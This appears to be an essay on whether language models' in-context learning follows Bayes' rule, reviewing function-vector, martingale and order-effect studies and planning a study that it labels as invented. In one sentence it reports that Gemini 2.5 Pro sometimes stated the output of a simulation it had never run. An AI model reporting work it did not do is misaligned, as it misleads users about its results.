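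Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged each attention head's output over correct demonstrations of a task, then inserted this average while the model read demonstrations with shuffled labels. They selected the heads that did most to restore the right answer and summed those heads' average outputs to get the function vector. Yin and Steinhardt later compared these function-vector heads with induction heads.

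Adding this vector to GPT-J's representation of the last token raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent without demonstrations, and from 39.1 to 90.8 per cent with shuffled ones. For the largest Llama 2 model, accuracy without demonstrations rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. These tests included only queries that the models could answer with ten correct demonstrations, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

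The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued prompts of the form "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", adding the vector raised the share of continuations containing an antonym from 0.3 to 67.7 per cent. So the vector's effect doesn't depend on a prompt that looks like the original demonstrations.

Some function vectors could be combined arithmetically. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item in a list, added the vector for giving the first country's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. GPT-J then named the last country's capital 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent from ten demonstrations. This somewhat supports compositional task selection, but the same method was right only 7 per cent of the time when the model had to give the last word's antonym.

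### Do instructions and demonstrations produce the same vector?

Davidson and colleagues extended Todd and colleagues' method to instructions, such as a request to map a country to its capital. They used about 50 tasks and mainly Llama models with 3 or 8 billion parameters. In the best models, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

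Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for demonstrations. The two sets shared only seven heads in the 3-billion-weight models and four in the 8-billion-weight ones. They concluded that models process the two kinds of prompt through different but partly overlapping mechanisms. The overlap is small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average.

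Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which suggests they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. This counts against a single shared representation of the task, but source invariance doesn't require one. Its prediction is about answers, and two different internal vectors could lead to the same answer. A model might represent the same task differently because it needs to remember the format.

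In one example from Opiełka and colleagues, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights was given the query "salty". An antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts raised the probability of French word beginnings such as "su" and "dou", and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The researchers then chose attention heads whose outputs were similar across formats. The resulting "concept vectors" raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, though they generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the vector came from prompts in the same format as the query.

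### What a failed transplant shows

A transplant can fail because the experimenters chose the wrong heads or the wrong layer. Davidson and colleagues therefore say they can't prove that no common representation exists. In their tests, the usual layer seemed a poor choice for the 8-billion-weight base model. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their outputs deviate from a prediction based on averages. For one task, only two of its ten heads were also chosen by Todd and colleagues' method, and the score rose from 0.27 to 0.37.

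A single vector may also be too limited for the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-7B on changing lower-case letters to capitals and capitals to lower case. Task vectors scored 91 and 99 per cent on the separate tasks. When one prompt mixed both directions, ordinary prompting scored 100 per cent but the task vector only 55. The model could do the combined task from an ordinary prompt, so the failed transplant doesn't show that the model had failed to identify the task.

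Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like a single demonstration that blends all those in the prompt. In their simplified transformer, one demonstration can produce only a rank-one rule, so every output is a multiple of the same vector. If such a rule turns *x* into *y* and *y* back into *x*, both must be multiples of that vector, so *y* = *ax* and *x* = *ay*. Then *a*² = 1, and the rule can only leave the input unchanged or reverse its sign. This fits the two exceptions they found, copying and antonyms.

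The blended demonstration would have to be much better than an ordinary one, because Llama-13B scored 85 per cent on grammatical tasks with a task vector and 56 per cent with a single real demonstration. This is possible, since the vector came from ten demonstrations, but the gap means that a task vector and a single real demonstration are not interchangeable in practice.

Before comparing sources, experimenters should therefore show that a transplant works when the source and format stay the same. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successful if the model's performance with it is close to that with ordinary prompting and better than with no demonstrations. If instruction vectors meet this standard in their own setting but fail where demonstration vectors succeed, this is evidence that the two kinds of vector are not interchangeable. To test source invariance,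 experimenters still have to compare the answers the model gives to the original prompts.

### Why a successful transplant doesn't identify a stored task

A vector can carry a rule that the model has just learned. A transformer that performs ridge regression could estimate eight new coefficients from the demonstrations and pass them to its later layers. Moving those coefficients to another prompt would transfer the rule perfectly, even though the rule was never in the training data. Hendel and colleagues describe the first half of in-context learning as a learning algorithm that turns demonstrations into a vector.

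Their tasks and Todd and colleagues' are mostly familiar ones, such as translation and naming capital cities. When a transplanted vector leads a model to answer "Cairo" for Egypt, the fact must come from the weights, because the demonstrations listed other countries. But this doesn't show that the task itself was stored, since the model could also use stored facts to carry out a new rule. Gibson and colleagues knew all the training chains and had already shown that the model behaved like a predictor restricted to those chains, so they could say that their transplant selected one of them.

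The experimenters could extract vectors from a pretrained model for rules drawn at random, such as the restaurant rule that gives each of 40 features a positive or negative point. They should first confirm that the model can learn the rule from ordinary demonstrations. If the rule's vector then works on new reviews and scores higher than every permitted combination of training tasks, it carries something the model learned from the context. If vectors work for familiar tasks but not for these rules, the model may be selecting known tasks, or the rules may be too complex to fit into one vector. Testing familiar tasks that are just as complex would help distinguish these explanations.

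## Checking whether predictions follow Bayes' rule

Most of the tests so far require some idea of which tasks were in the training data. But exact Bayesian prediction, the strictest form of the hypothesis, has a consequence that experimenters can check using only the model's predictions, including those it makes after text it has generated itself.

### The martingale property

Suppose a model has read some coin flips and gives a probability that the next one is heads. The experimenter lets it generate several more flips, leaves them in the prompt and measures the probability again. One continuation may raise the probability and another may lower it, but for a Bayesian predictor of independent flips, the average over all continuations equals the original value. The generated flips contain no information from outside the model, so they shouldn't raise or lower its prediction on average.

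A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value is its present value. If *Z*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th item and the model has read *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>*n*</sub>, the martingale property is

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\quad\text{for every } k\ge 1$$

The left side is the prediction for the next item. The right side is the prediction for the item *k* places ahead, averaged over everything the model might generate in between.

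The property follows from exchangeability. Swapping items *n* + 1 and *n* + *k* does not change the probability of an exchangeable sequence. Summing over all possible values of the other new items therefore gives the same joint probability for the first *n* items and *z*, whether *z* is in position *n* + 1 or *n* + *k*. Dividing both joint probabilities by the probability of the first *n* items gives the equation. By de Finetti's theorem, this covers every Bayesian predictor of independent draws from an unknown source.

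After *h* heads in *n* flips, the coin-flipping program from the discussion of that theorem gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After three heads in four flips, this is 4/6, or 2/3. If the program generates another head, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it generates a tail, it falls to 4/7. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as before.

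If the program instead counts the latest flip twice, it gives heads a probability of 4/7, or 0.57, after heads, heads, heads, tails. Another head would raise this to 6/8, and another tail would lower it to 4/8. Weighted by the program's own probabilities for the next flip, the average is 4/7 × 0.75 + 3/7 × 0.5 = 0.64. Bayes' rule applied to independent flips would keep the average at 0.57, so the program's predictions can't come from it.

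Passing the test is weak evidence, though. A program that always answers 0.5 passes without learning anything. So does one that copies a randomly chosen earlier flip. After three heads in four flips, it gives heads a probability of 3/4, and its expected prediction after one more flip is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5, which is also 3/4. Violations of the martingale property can count against exact Bayesian prediction, but the test can't distinguish task selection from prompt copying.

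### Coin flips, numbers and patient records

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all released in 2023 or earlier. To explain why the property matters, they imagine a drug company running a trial of 100 patients. After the first 50, the company has a language model generate data for the rest, so that the company can decide whether to stop the trial early. If the property fails, the model's estimate for a patient can depend on how many other patients it has already generated.

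Their prompts said that the items were independent draws from one source, then listed 20, 50 or 100 of them. The model generated a continuation half as long or twice as long as the list, usually 200 times for each setting. Falck and colleagues summarised the continuations with two statistics. If *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>*m*</sub> are the items of one continuation, the first is

$$T_1=\operatorname{average}\left[\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\big(g(y_i)-g(y_{i+m/2})\big)\right]$$

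where *g* is either the item's value or its square, and the average is over all continuations. This is the average over the first half of a continuation minus the average over the second half, so it should be close to zero unless the predictions drift. The second statistic is

$$T_2=\operatorname{average}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}y_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_{i+k})\right]$$

The second check compares how closely each item is related to the next one and to the one *k* places later. A model that strictly alternated heads and tails would fail this check, but it would pass the first because both halves would contain the same number of heads.

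Even an exact Bayesian predictor would rarely score zero with a limited number of continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore ran one through the same procedure and checked whether each language model's score fell within the 95 per cent range of that predictor's scores.

| Data | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, coded as 0 and 1 | Probability of a 1 is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | After 50 flips, most models were within the range on continuations of 25, but left it more often on continuations of 100 |
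| Numbers | Normal distribution with variance 1 and mean −1, 0 or 1 | With a mean of −1, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on continuations of 50; with a mean of 0, short continuations often passed |
| Patient records in words | Half the patients have a fever; 70 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the others have the disease | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short continuations |

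GPT-4 was the main exception on short runs of coin flips, where it failed for two of the three coins. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B continued 100 flips for another 1,000, their outputs drifted steadily towards 1. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations", because the model changes its prediction in response to its own outputs.

The choice of prior can't easily explain the departure from exact Bayesian prediction. After 50 flips, replacing the reference predictor's uniform prior with one that strongly favours zeros moved the range by only about 0.0001. GPT-3.5's success on the numbers is also weak evidence for exact Bayesian prediction. If a Bayesian predictor knows that each number has a variance of 1, the variance of its predictions is 1 plus its uncertainty about the mean. GPT-3.5's continuations had a variance of 0.71, which no prior over the mean can produce.

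A third test measured uncertainty. Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's bias from each continuation, then measured the spread between the 25th and 75th percentiles of these estimates. If the continuation is always half as long as the observed sequence, the spread should halve when the number of observed flips quadruples. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after few flips, yet its spread was too wide after many. A strong prior around the true bias would explain the early overconfidence but would make the spread after many flips too narrow. Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 came closest to the Bayesian rate.

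Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. This conclusion is right for exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data by these models, but some of the models came close on short runs of coin flips, the easiest setting. The failures on long continuations are weaker evidence because small errors accumulate, which is why they concentrated on short continuations and removed outlying ones. They also acknowledge that small synthetic datasets differ from ordinary language tasks.

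GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the cause, but they had no pair of models that differed only in tuning. Further training of the smaller GPT-3 on similar data improved its results, though it still didn't pass every check.

### Answering the same question repeatedly

The result is somewhat different for more ordinary questions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer a multiple-choice question many times in a row, keeping all the earlier answers in the prompt. Because the question had only a few possible answers, they could read the probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

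In the main example, Llama's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers from separate runs removed most of the drift. Further training with a loss that penalises the difference between a model's early and late predictions also removed most of it, but this is evidence about what a model can learn to do, not how the original model behaves.

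Kim and colleagues point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't establish it, since the predictions could still depend on earlier answers in the wrong way. They attribute the stability to the model reading its past answers as a summary of its uncertainty. Copying would also keep the average stable, as it does in the program that repeats a random earlier flip.

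Stable predictions can also be less accurate. On the benchmark CommonsenseQA, Llama's accuracy was 78 per cent when it answered each question once, but 50 per cent when Kim and colleagues used the frequencies in a long series of answers. Starting the series with five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78 per cent. Without those answers, the model had evidently settled on something other than its original prediction, which a Bayesian predictor wouldn't do on average.

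### What an order effect costs

A single order effect is enough to refute exact Bayesian prediction of exchangeable data. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, which they have since revised, accept this but argue that it matters more how much prediction suffers. If a model gives probability *q* to what actually comes next, its loss is −log₂ *q* bits. When the data follow a Bayesian reference predictor *b*, the model's average extra loss per item is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

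$$D(b\,\|\,q)=\sum_{z} b(z)\log_2\frac{b(z)}{q(z)}$$

For example, if the reference gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the model gives it 0.6, the extra loss is 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.4), or about 0.03 bits.

Chlon and colleagues then split this loss into two parts. Let *q*<sub>*g*</sub> be the model's prediction when the prompt has order *g*, and let *q̄* be its average prediction over the permitted orders. The reference ignores order, so

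$$\operatorname{average}_g D(b\,\|\,q_g)=D(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J$$

The first term is the error that remains after averaging over orders. *J*, which is never negative, is the extra loss from using a single order. Suppose the reference gives heads 0.6, while the model gives it 0.5 in one order and 0.7 in the other. The model's average equals the reference, so the first term is zero, but using either order alone adds about 0.03 bits of loss. A model can therefore be Bayesian "in expectation" even when its prediction in each order is wrong.

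The main experiments used two sizes of Qwen2.5 and prompts of 256 symbols. With two possible symbols, the average extra loss per prediction was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-weight model. With four symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Chlon and colleagues mixed 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into the predictions to keep every symbol's probability away from zero.

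These losses are small in absolute terms but large relative to what an ideal predictor would lose after 256 flips. An ideal predictor that has seen *N* flips loses roughly 0.72/*N* bits per flip compared with one that knows the coin's bias, which is only 0.003 bits after 256 flips. Adding the smaller model's extra 0.020 bits gives 0.023, which an ideal predictor would lose after about 30 flips. The larger model's loss matches an ideal predictor's after about 50 flips. By this measure, both models fail to use most of the evidence in their prompts.

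Most of the waste seems to come from the order. When Chlon and colleagues averaged predictions over orders, the divergence from the reference fell to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits. But they calculated those values with the two distributions swapped, so subtracting them from the earlier figures wouldn't give *J* exactly.

Their other experiments trace the order effect to positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about each token's position. Small transformers they trained without it gave the same prediction for every order, apart from rounding errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers at each demonstration cut the variance between orders by a factor of about 21 but made the predictions slightly worse. In a control task where the first demonstration carried special meaning, the same change made them much worse. Averaging over orders is appropriate only when the order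 carries no information.

### Closer to Bayes than to what?

After 256 symbols, almost any reasonable method gives nearly the same prediction, so a model's closeness to a Bayesian predictor is only weak evidence that it follows Bayes' rule. Chlon and colleagues therefore also used shorter prompts and compared the models with a frequentist predictor, which uses the proportion of each symbol so far. After four heads in a row, the frequentist predictor gives tails a probability of zero, while the Bayesian reference, which adds half a count to each symbol's total, gives tails 0.1.

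With four observations, the order-averaged predictions of the 7-billion-weight model were closer to the Bayesian reference by 0.13 bits for two symbols and 0.76 bits for four. With 256 observations, the difference was 0.001 bits or less. Chlon and colleagues concede that results from prompts of that length are inconclusive.

The frequentist predictor is easy to beat because it gives unseen symbols zero probability, which is an obvious mistake. The comparison shows that the models give these symbols some probability, which many rough methods would also do. When Chlon and colleagues used the rule that adds one count for each symbol, the differences were small and went in both directions. That rule is itself Bayesian, with a uniform prior, so it couldn't have served as a non-Bayesian alternative. A predictor that smooths its frequencies but violates exchangeability, such as the program that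 counts the latest flip twice, would be a more demanding test.

This doesn't defend exact Bayesian prediction against Falck and colleagues, and Chlon and colleagues don't claim that it does. They defend the weaker claim that predictions stay close to a Bayesian reference. That claim is reasonable, but it can fail only if someone sets a limit on the loss beforehand. The decomposition itself can't fail, because it assigns a loss to any predictor, including one that ignores the prompt.

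The extra loss due to order also varies with the task, so a limit set for coin flips won't apply to other tasks. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the demonstrations reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.003 bits. On questions with retrieved evidence in arbitrary order, averaging reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token for the same model and 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B.

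Even a very small loss would be weak evidence for task selection here, because the reference predictor has a prior over every possible coin, as the general predictor does in the urn experiments.

### When Bayes' rule predicts an order effect

A Bayesian predictor should be sensitive to order if order matters under its prior. For example, suppose a coin repeats its last result 80 per cent of the time. After a head, the probability of heads is 0.8 on the next flip and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on the one after. A predictor that gives these probabilities is exactly right but still fails the martingale test.

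Xie and colleagues' theory is of this kind. It treats each concept as a hidden Markov model, so the words are not exchangeable, and the hidden state at the end of one demonstration can affect the start of the next. Order effects therefore don't refute their version of Bayesian inference outright. Falck and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but add that Xie and colleagues' other assumptions make the model behave almost as if the demonstrations were independent draws. If so, shuffling whole demonstrations should have little effect. But the order made a large difference to accuracy in Xie and colleagues' own small models, so those assumptions evidently didn't hold well even there.

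Falck and colleagues' prompts state that the flips are independent, which makes it harder to defend sensitivity to order. Still, a model may have learned that people often make up sequences labelled as coin flips. As Bigelow and colleagues explain, people avoid long runs when they do this, so a model that imitates this text would be right to treat the order as informative. Anyone who relies on this explanation should say in advance which dependence between flips the training text contains and how large an order effect it would cause.

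Bigelow and colleagues' own experiments depended on the order of the flips. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a sequence was random, and also had it continue repeated patterns such as heads-tails-tails. Only three of the 64 possible six-flip continuations fit a three-flip pattern, one for each place where the repetition could resume. As the context grew, the total probability of these three continuations rose along an S-shaped curve from a low plateau to a high one. They took this sharp rise, too, as evidence of selection rather than averaging.

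Bayes' rule predicts how sharp the change should be. A fair coin produces each flip with a probability of one half, while the pattern fixes every flip, so each flip that fits doubles the odds in favour of the pattern. If those odds start at one to 2²⁰, or about one to a million, the pattern's posterior probability is 6 per cent after 16 flips and 94 per cent after 24. Averaging the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, should therefore produce an S-shaped curve that rises mostly over those eight flips, while choosing the more probable hypothesis should produce a jump at the twentieth flip.

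An experimenter can check this by calculating the pattern's posterior probability, *w*, from the model's predictions. A predictor that averages over only these two hypotheses gives the next flip a probability of *w* + (1 − *w*)/2 of fitting the pattern, so a prediction of 0.75 means that *w* is 0.5. If the odds, *w*/(1 − *w*), don't double with each flip that fits the pattern, the model isn't averaging over these two hypotheses by Bayes' rule.

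### Comparing a prior with its posterior

Another way to test whether a model follows Bayes' rule is to estimate its prior, calculate what the posterior should be after some demonstrations, and compare this with the model's predictions. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) tried this with GPT-3.5 on medical prediction tasks.

They told the model to behave like a linear model, which multiplies each of a patient's measurements by a coefficient and adds up the results. Before giving it any demonstrations, they asked for predictions on 25 made-up patients and calculated the coefficients that best fitted those predictions. They repeated this with 100 wordings of the task, five times each, and treated the spread of coefficients as the model's prior. They estimated its posterior in the same way, but with 25 demonstrations in the prompt. They then used computer simulation to apply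 Bayes' rule to the estimated prior and the demonstrations, and compared the result with the estimated posterior.

The two posteriors agreed well on a diabetes dataset but not on a heart disease dataset. On the breast cancer and thyroid datasets, GPT-3.5's predictions were too far from linear for the comparison to mean much. Capstick and colleagues didn't run the posterior test on a fifth dataset because its records were private. They conclude that the model applies Bayes' rule inconsistently.

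One agreement and one disagreement can't support a much stronger conclusion than that. The method also treats differences between wordings as if they were the model's uncertainty about the coefficients. A model that was certain of its coefficients but interpreted each wording slightly differently would seem to have a broad prior. Repeating the comparison separately for each wording would show how much this affects the result.

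### Stated probabilities and implicit ones

Capstick and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5 for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient. The difference between these priors and the ones they had inferred from its predictions was between 0.15 and 0.39, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the maximum difference. They suspect that prompting can elicit knowledge that the model doesn't use when it predicts.

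So experimenters shouldn't assume that a probability written in the model's output is the one used to choose its next word. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the related point that a next-token probability can be high while the model remains uncertain about the task. For example, a model might assign a probability near 1 to "The" as the first word of its reply while several answers are still likely.

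Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, studied the probabilities that more recent models state. They first checked whether these were consistent with each other, using Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. If a model gives 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes of which exactly one will happen, someone who buys both bets at those prices pays 1.10 and gets back 1. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about future events in 30 scenarios. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half the sets of answers usually allowed a Dutch book. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

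They then tested updating in an invented world with eight protein classes and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior, the probability distributions behind the experiments and the results so far, and the model had to state the posterior. Without reasoning, all five models departed substantially from Bayes' rule. By the end, they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than a Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior when they used it, and their remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

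In a harder version, no formula gives the probabilities of the results, so the model needs to run a simulation. Using reasoning alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but sometimes reported the output of a simulation it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and nearly matched the Bayesian reference.

They also used the game of Twenty Questions, which has no external list of correct probabilities. They asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal, combined these values by Bayes' rule, and compared the result with the posterior the model stated. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This test measures whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, so a model could pass even if its estimates about animals were entirely wrong.

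These results don't overturn Falck and colleagues' findings, because they concern a different ability. In the protein tasks, the prompt contains the prior and everything needed to work out the likelihoods. Calculating the posterior step by step shows that a model can use Bayes' theorem when a problem calls for it. When the model runs code, the Python program does much of the calculation outside the network. Neither result shows that the model infers a task in this way when it reads a few labelled reviews. Conversely, a model that can't write down a correct posterior may still have next-token probabilities that follow Bayes' rule closely.

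Experimenters can test the connection by collecting a model's stated posterior and its next-word probabilities from the same prompts. In the biography example, the first kind of sentence had a posterior of 0.64 after two demonstrations, which implied a probability of 0.58 that a nationality would come next. If a model's stated posterior is 0.64 but it assigns a probability of 0.73 to a nationality, its prediction isn't based on that posterior, assuming it uses the same two kinds of sentence.

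A reasoning model's final probabilities depend on the chain of thought it sampled. One chain may lead to near certainty in one answer, while another from the same prompt leads to the opposite answer. To find what the model predicts from the prompt, experimenters have to sample many chains and average the final probabilities. They should also run the prompt with reasoning disabled and report that result separately, because a model could follow Bayes' rule in one mode and violate it in the other.

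## Planning a whole study and judging its result

Each control described so far rules out one explanation, so a study needs several of them. Researchers also have to decide what each possible result would mean before they see any results. The following study and its results are invented.

### The plan

The researchers are testing the hypothesis that their model selects from tasks it learned in training. The model reads 32 restaurant reviews labelled "lamp" or "river", then labels a new one. The two words swap meanings in half the prompts, so no fixed rule can score more than 50 per cent overall. The researchers add 5 points in case their search of the training corpus missed a few documents that use these words as labels. Their hypothesis predicts an accuracy of at most 55 per cent.

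In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens calls a limit like this a non-nil null hypothesis, meaning that the value to reject isn't zero effect. A limit of exactly 50 per cent would be too easy to exceed. With 40,000 reviews, a score of 51 per cent would be four standard errors above it, but nobody would take that as a sign of learning. Mayo and Spanos (2006) warn against tests that are too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

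The second danger is low power. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 400 reviews, this study has about an 80 per cent chance of showing that the model exceeds the limit if its true accuracy is 62 per cent. If its true accuracy is 57 per cent, the study would probably fail to show this.

The researchers then preregister the study by publishing a dated plan of the analysis before they collect any answers. In *Preregistration and Transparency*, Lakens recommends that the plan include the analysis script, tested on simulated data, and state which results would corroborate the prediction, falsify it or be inconclusive. The researchers can simulate answers with three short programs: one that selects a fixed rule, one that copies the nearest demonstration and one that fits a rule to the demonstrations. If the script gives the wrong result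 for any of these programs, they can correct it before running the model.

The plan also has to specify how the script turns probabilities into answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example with true-or-false questions, where the model's probability for the right answer varies across questions and is spread evenly between one third and one. If the model draws its answers at random from its probabilities, it scores 67 per cent on average. If the script always takes the more probable answer, the score is 75 per cent. The researchers count the more probable of "lamp" and "river" as the model's answer.

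### Which explanations fall

Half of the 400 reviews were online with ratings before the model's training cutoff, and the other half are new. A separate set contains 120 conflict items, all new.

| Reviews | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 71% | 67–75% |
| 200 older | 72% | 66–78% |
| 200 written after the cutoff | 70% | 64–76% |
| 120 conflict items | 65% (78 rule's answers, 42 copied) | 56–74% |

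The result rules out **selection among training tasks**, because the whole interval for the 400 reviews is above 55 per cent. **Answer memorisation** can't explain 70 per cent accuracy on reviews written after training ended. **Copying the nearest demonstration** would have given the wrong word on every conflict item, but the model gave the right one on nearly two thirds of them.

A mixture of these three explanations might still have produced the 71 per cent. The conflict items are the best evidence against that. The items are new, so memorised answers don't help. Copying gives the wrong word, and selection gives the right one at most 55 per cent of the time, so no mixture can average more than 55 per cent. The model scored 65, but the lower end of its interval is only just above 55. If 65 per cent is the true accuracy, the researchers would have needed about 190 conflict items to have an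 80 per cent chance of excluding 55.

With only two labels, every mistake on a conflict item matches the answer that copying would give, so the 42 copied answers don't show that the model sometimes copies. The model made mistakes on 35 per cent of the conflict items and 29 per cent of the other reviews, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −4 to 16 points. Deleting the similar demonstrations would be a better test of copying.

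The model could still have either labelled the sentiment and then renamed the label, or learned a new rule. The philosopher Mayo (2024) holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have revealed a flaw in the claim if there were one. The claim that the model beats the 55 per cent limit has passed such a test, because a model with a true accuracy of 55 per cent and independent answers would score 71 per cent or more on 400 reviews less than once in a billion studies. The claim that the model learned a new rule has not passed a severe test, because renaming a familiar label could easily produce the same score.

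### Templates widen the error bars

The interval of 67 to 75 per cent treats the 400 answers as independent. In fact, the researchers used 20 prompt templates with 20 reviews each, and a confusing template can lower the score on all 20 of its reviews. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. With *m* reviews per template and a correlation of ρ between answers under the same template, the standard error grows by a factor of

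$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If ρ is 0.05, the factor is about 1.4 and the interval becomes 65 to 77 per cent. Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Even a factor of three would put the lower end of this interval at about 57 per cent. The conflict items have a smaller margin, since their interval starts at 55.5 per cent with six items per template and the same ρ.

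A study with a single template can't estimate this variation, and reporting only the best of many templates is worse. Lakens discusses an experiment in which Daryl Bem, a parapsychologist, tested whether people could predict where a picture would appear. Bem used five kinds of picture and reported success with one, erotic pictures, at *p* = 0.013. The usual correction for five tests lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, so the result would not have been significant. Researchers should average over all their templates, or choose one using reviews that they then leave out of the study.

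### When a hypothesis predicts no difference

If memorised answers didn't affect accuracy, it should be the same on older and newer reviews. The observed gap is 2 points, with a standard error of 4.5, so it isn't statistically significant. But that is weak evidence that there is no gap, because a small study could easily miss one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them had concluded there was no effect because a result was non-significant.

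An equivalence test asks instead whether the data exclude every gap large enough to matter. The researchers have to choose that size in advance. They expected a score of about 70 per cent, so if memory accounted for everything above chance on the older reviews, the gap would be about 20 points. They decided that a gap of 10 points, half of that, would be the smallest that mattered. Then they ran two one-sided tests, one against a gap of −10 and the other against a gap of +10:

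$$z_{\text{lower}}=\frac{2-(-10)}{4.5}\approx2.6\qquad z_{\text{upper}}=\frac{2-10}{4.5}\approx-1.8$$

Both are further from zero than 1.64, the threshold at the 5 per cent level, so the researchers can conclude that the gap is smaller than 10 points in either direction. Equivalently, the 90 per cent interval, −5.5 to 9.5, lies inside the bounds.

The choice of 10 points is debatable. Medicine sometimes has a better basis for the bound. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where patients report feeling slightly better after a change of 9 millimetres. No such standard exists here, so someone who thinks that 5 points of recall would matter can fairly call this result undetermined.

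Lakens also gives a formula for the sample size. In terms of accuracy, the number of reviews needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,a(1-a)\,(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta/2})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where *a* is the expected accuracy, Δ is the bound, and the two *z* values are 1.64 and 1.28 for a 5 per cent error rate and 80 per cent power. With *a* = 0.7, a bound of 10 points requires about 360 older and 360 newer reviews, and a bound of 5 points requires about 1,440 of each. With 200 of each, the researchers had only about a 40 per cent chance of establishing equivalence even if the true gap was zero. They were lucky to get a clear answer.

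The same test suits predictions that reordering the demonstrations or changing their source makes no difference. Nobody can refute the opposite claim, that there is an effect, unless it sets a bound below which effects are too small to matter, because its defender can always say that the effect was too small for the study to detect. Lakens makes this point about theories in general.

### Likelihood ratios

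A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same data are under two hypotheses. For the conflict items, imagine a copier that gives the copied answer 80 per cent of the time and a rule-follower that gives the rule's answer 80 per cent of the time. For 78 rule's answers and 42 copied ones, the ratio in favour of the rule-follower is

$$\frac{0.8^{78}\times0.2^{42}}{0.2^{78}\times0.8^{42}}=4^{36}\approx5\times10^{21}$$

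The very large ratio in favour of the rule-follower over the copier shows only that the copier fits the data very badly. The same data are about six times more probable if the model was guessing than if it was following the rule. The observed 65 per cent is 15 points from both the 50 per cent expected from guessing and the 80 per cent expected from the rule-follower, but scores vary less by chance around 80, so a miss of that size is less likely there. A study should therefore include guessing among the rival hypotheses and check whether the best-fitting hypothesis fits the data well in its own right.

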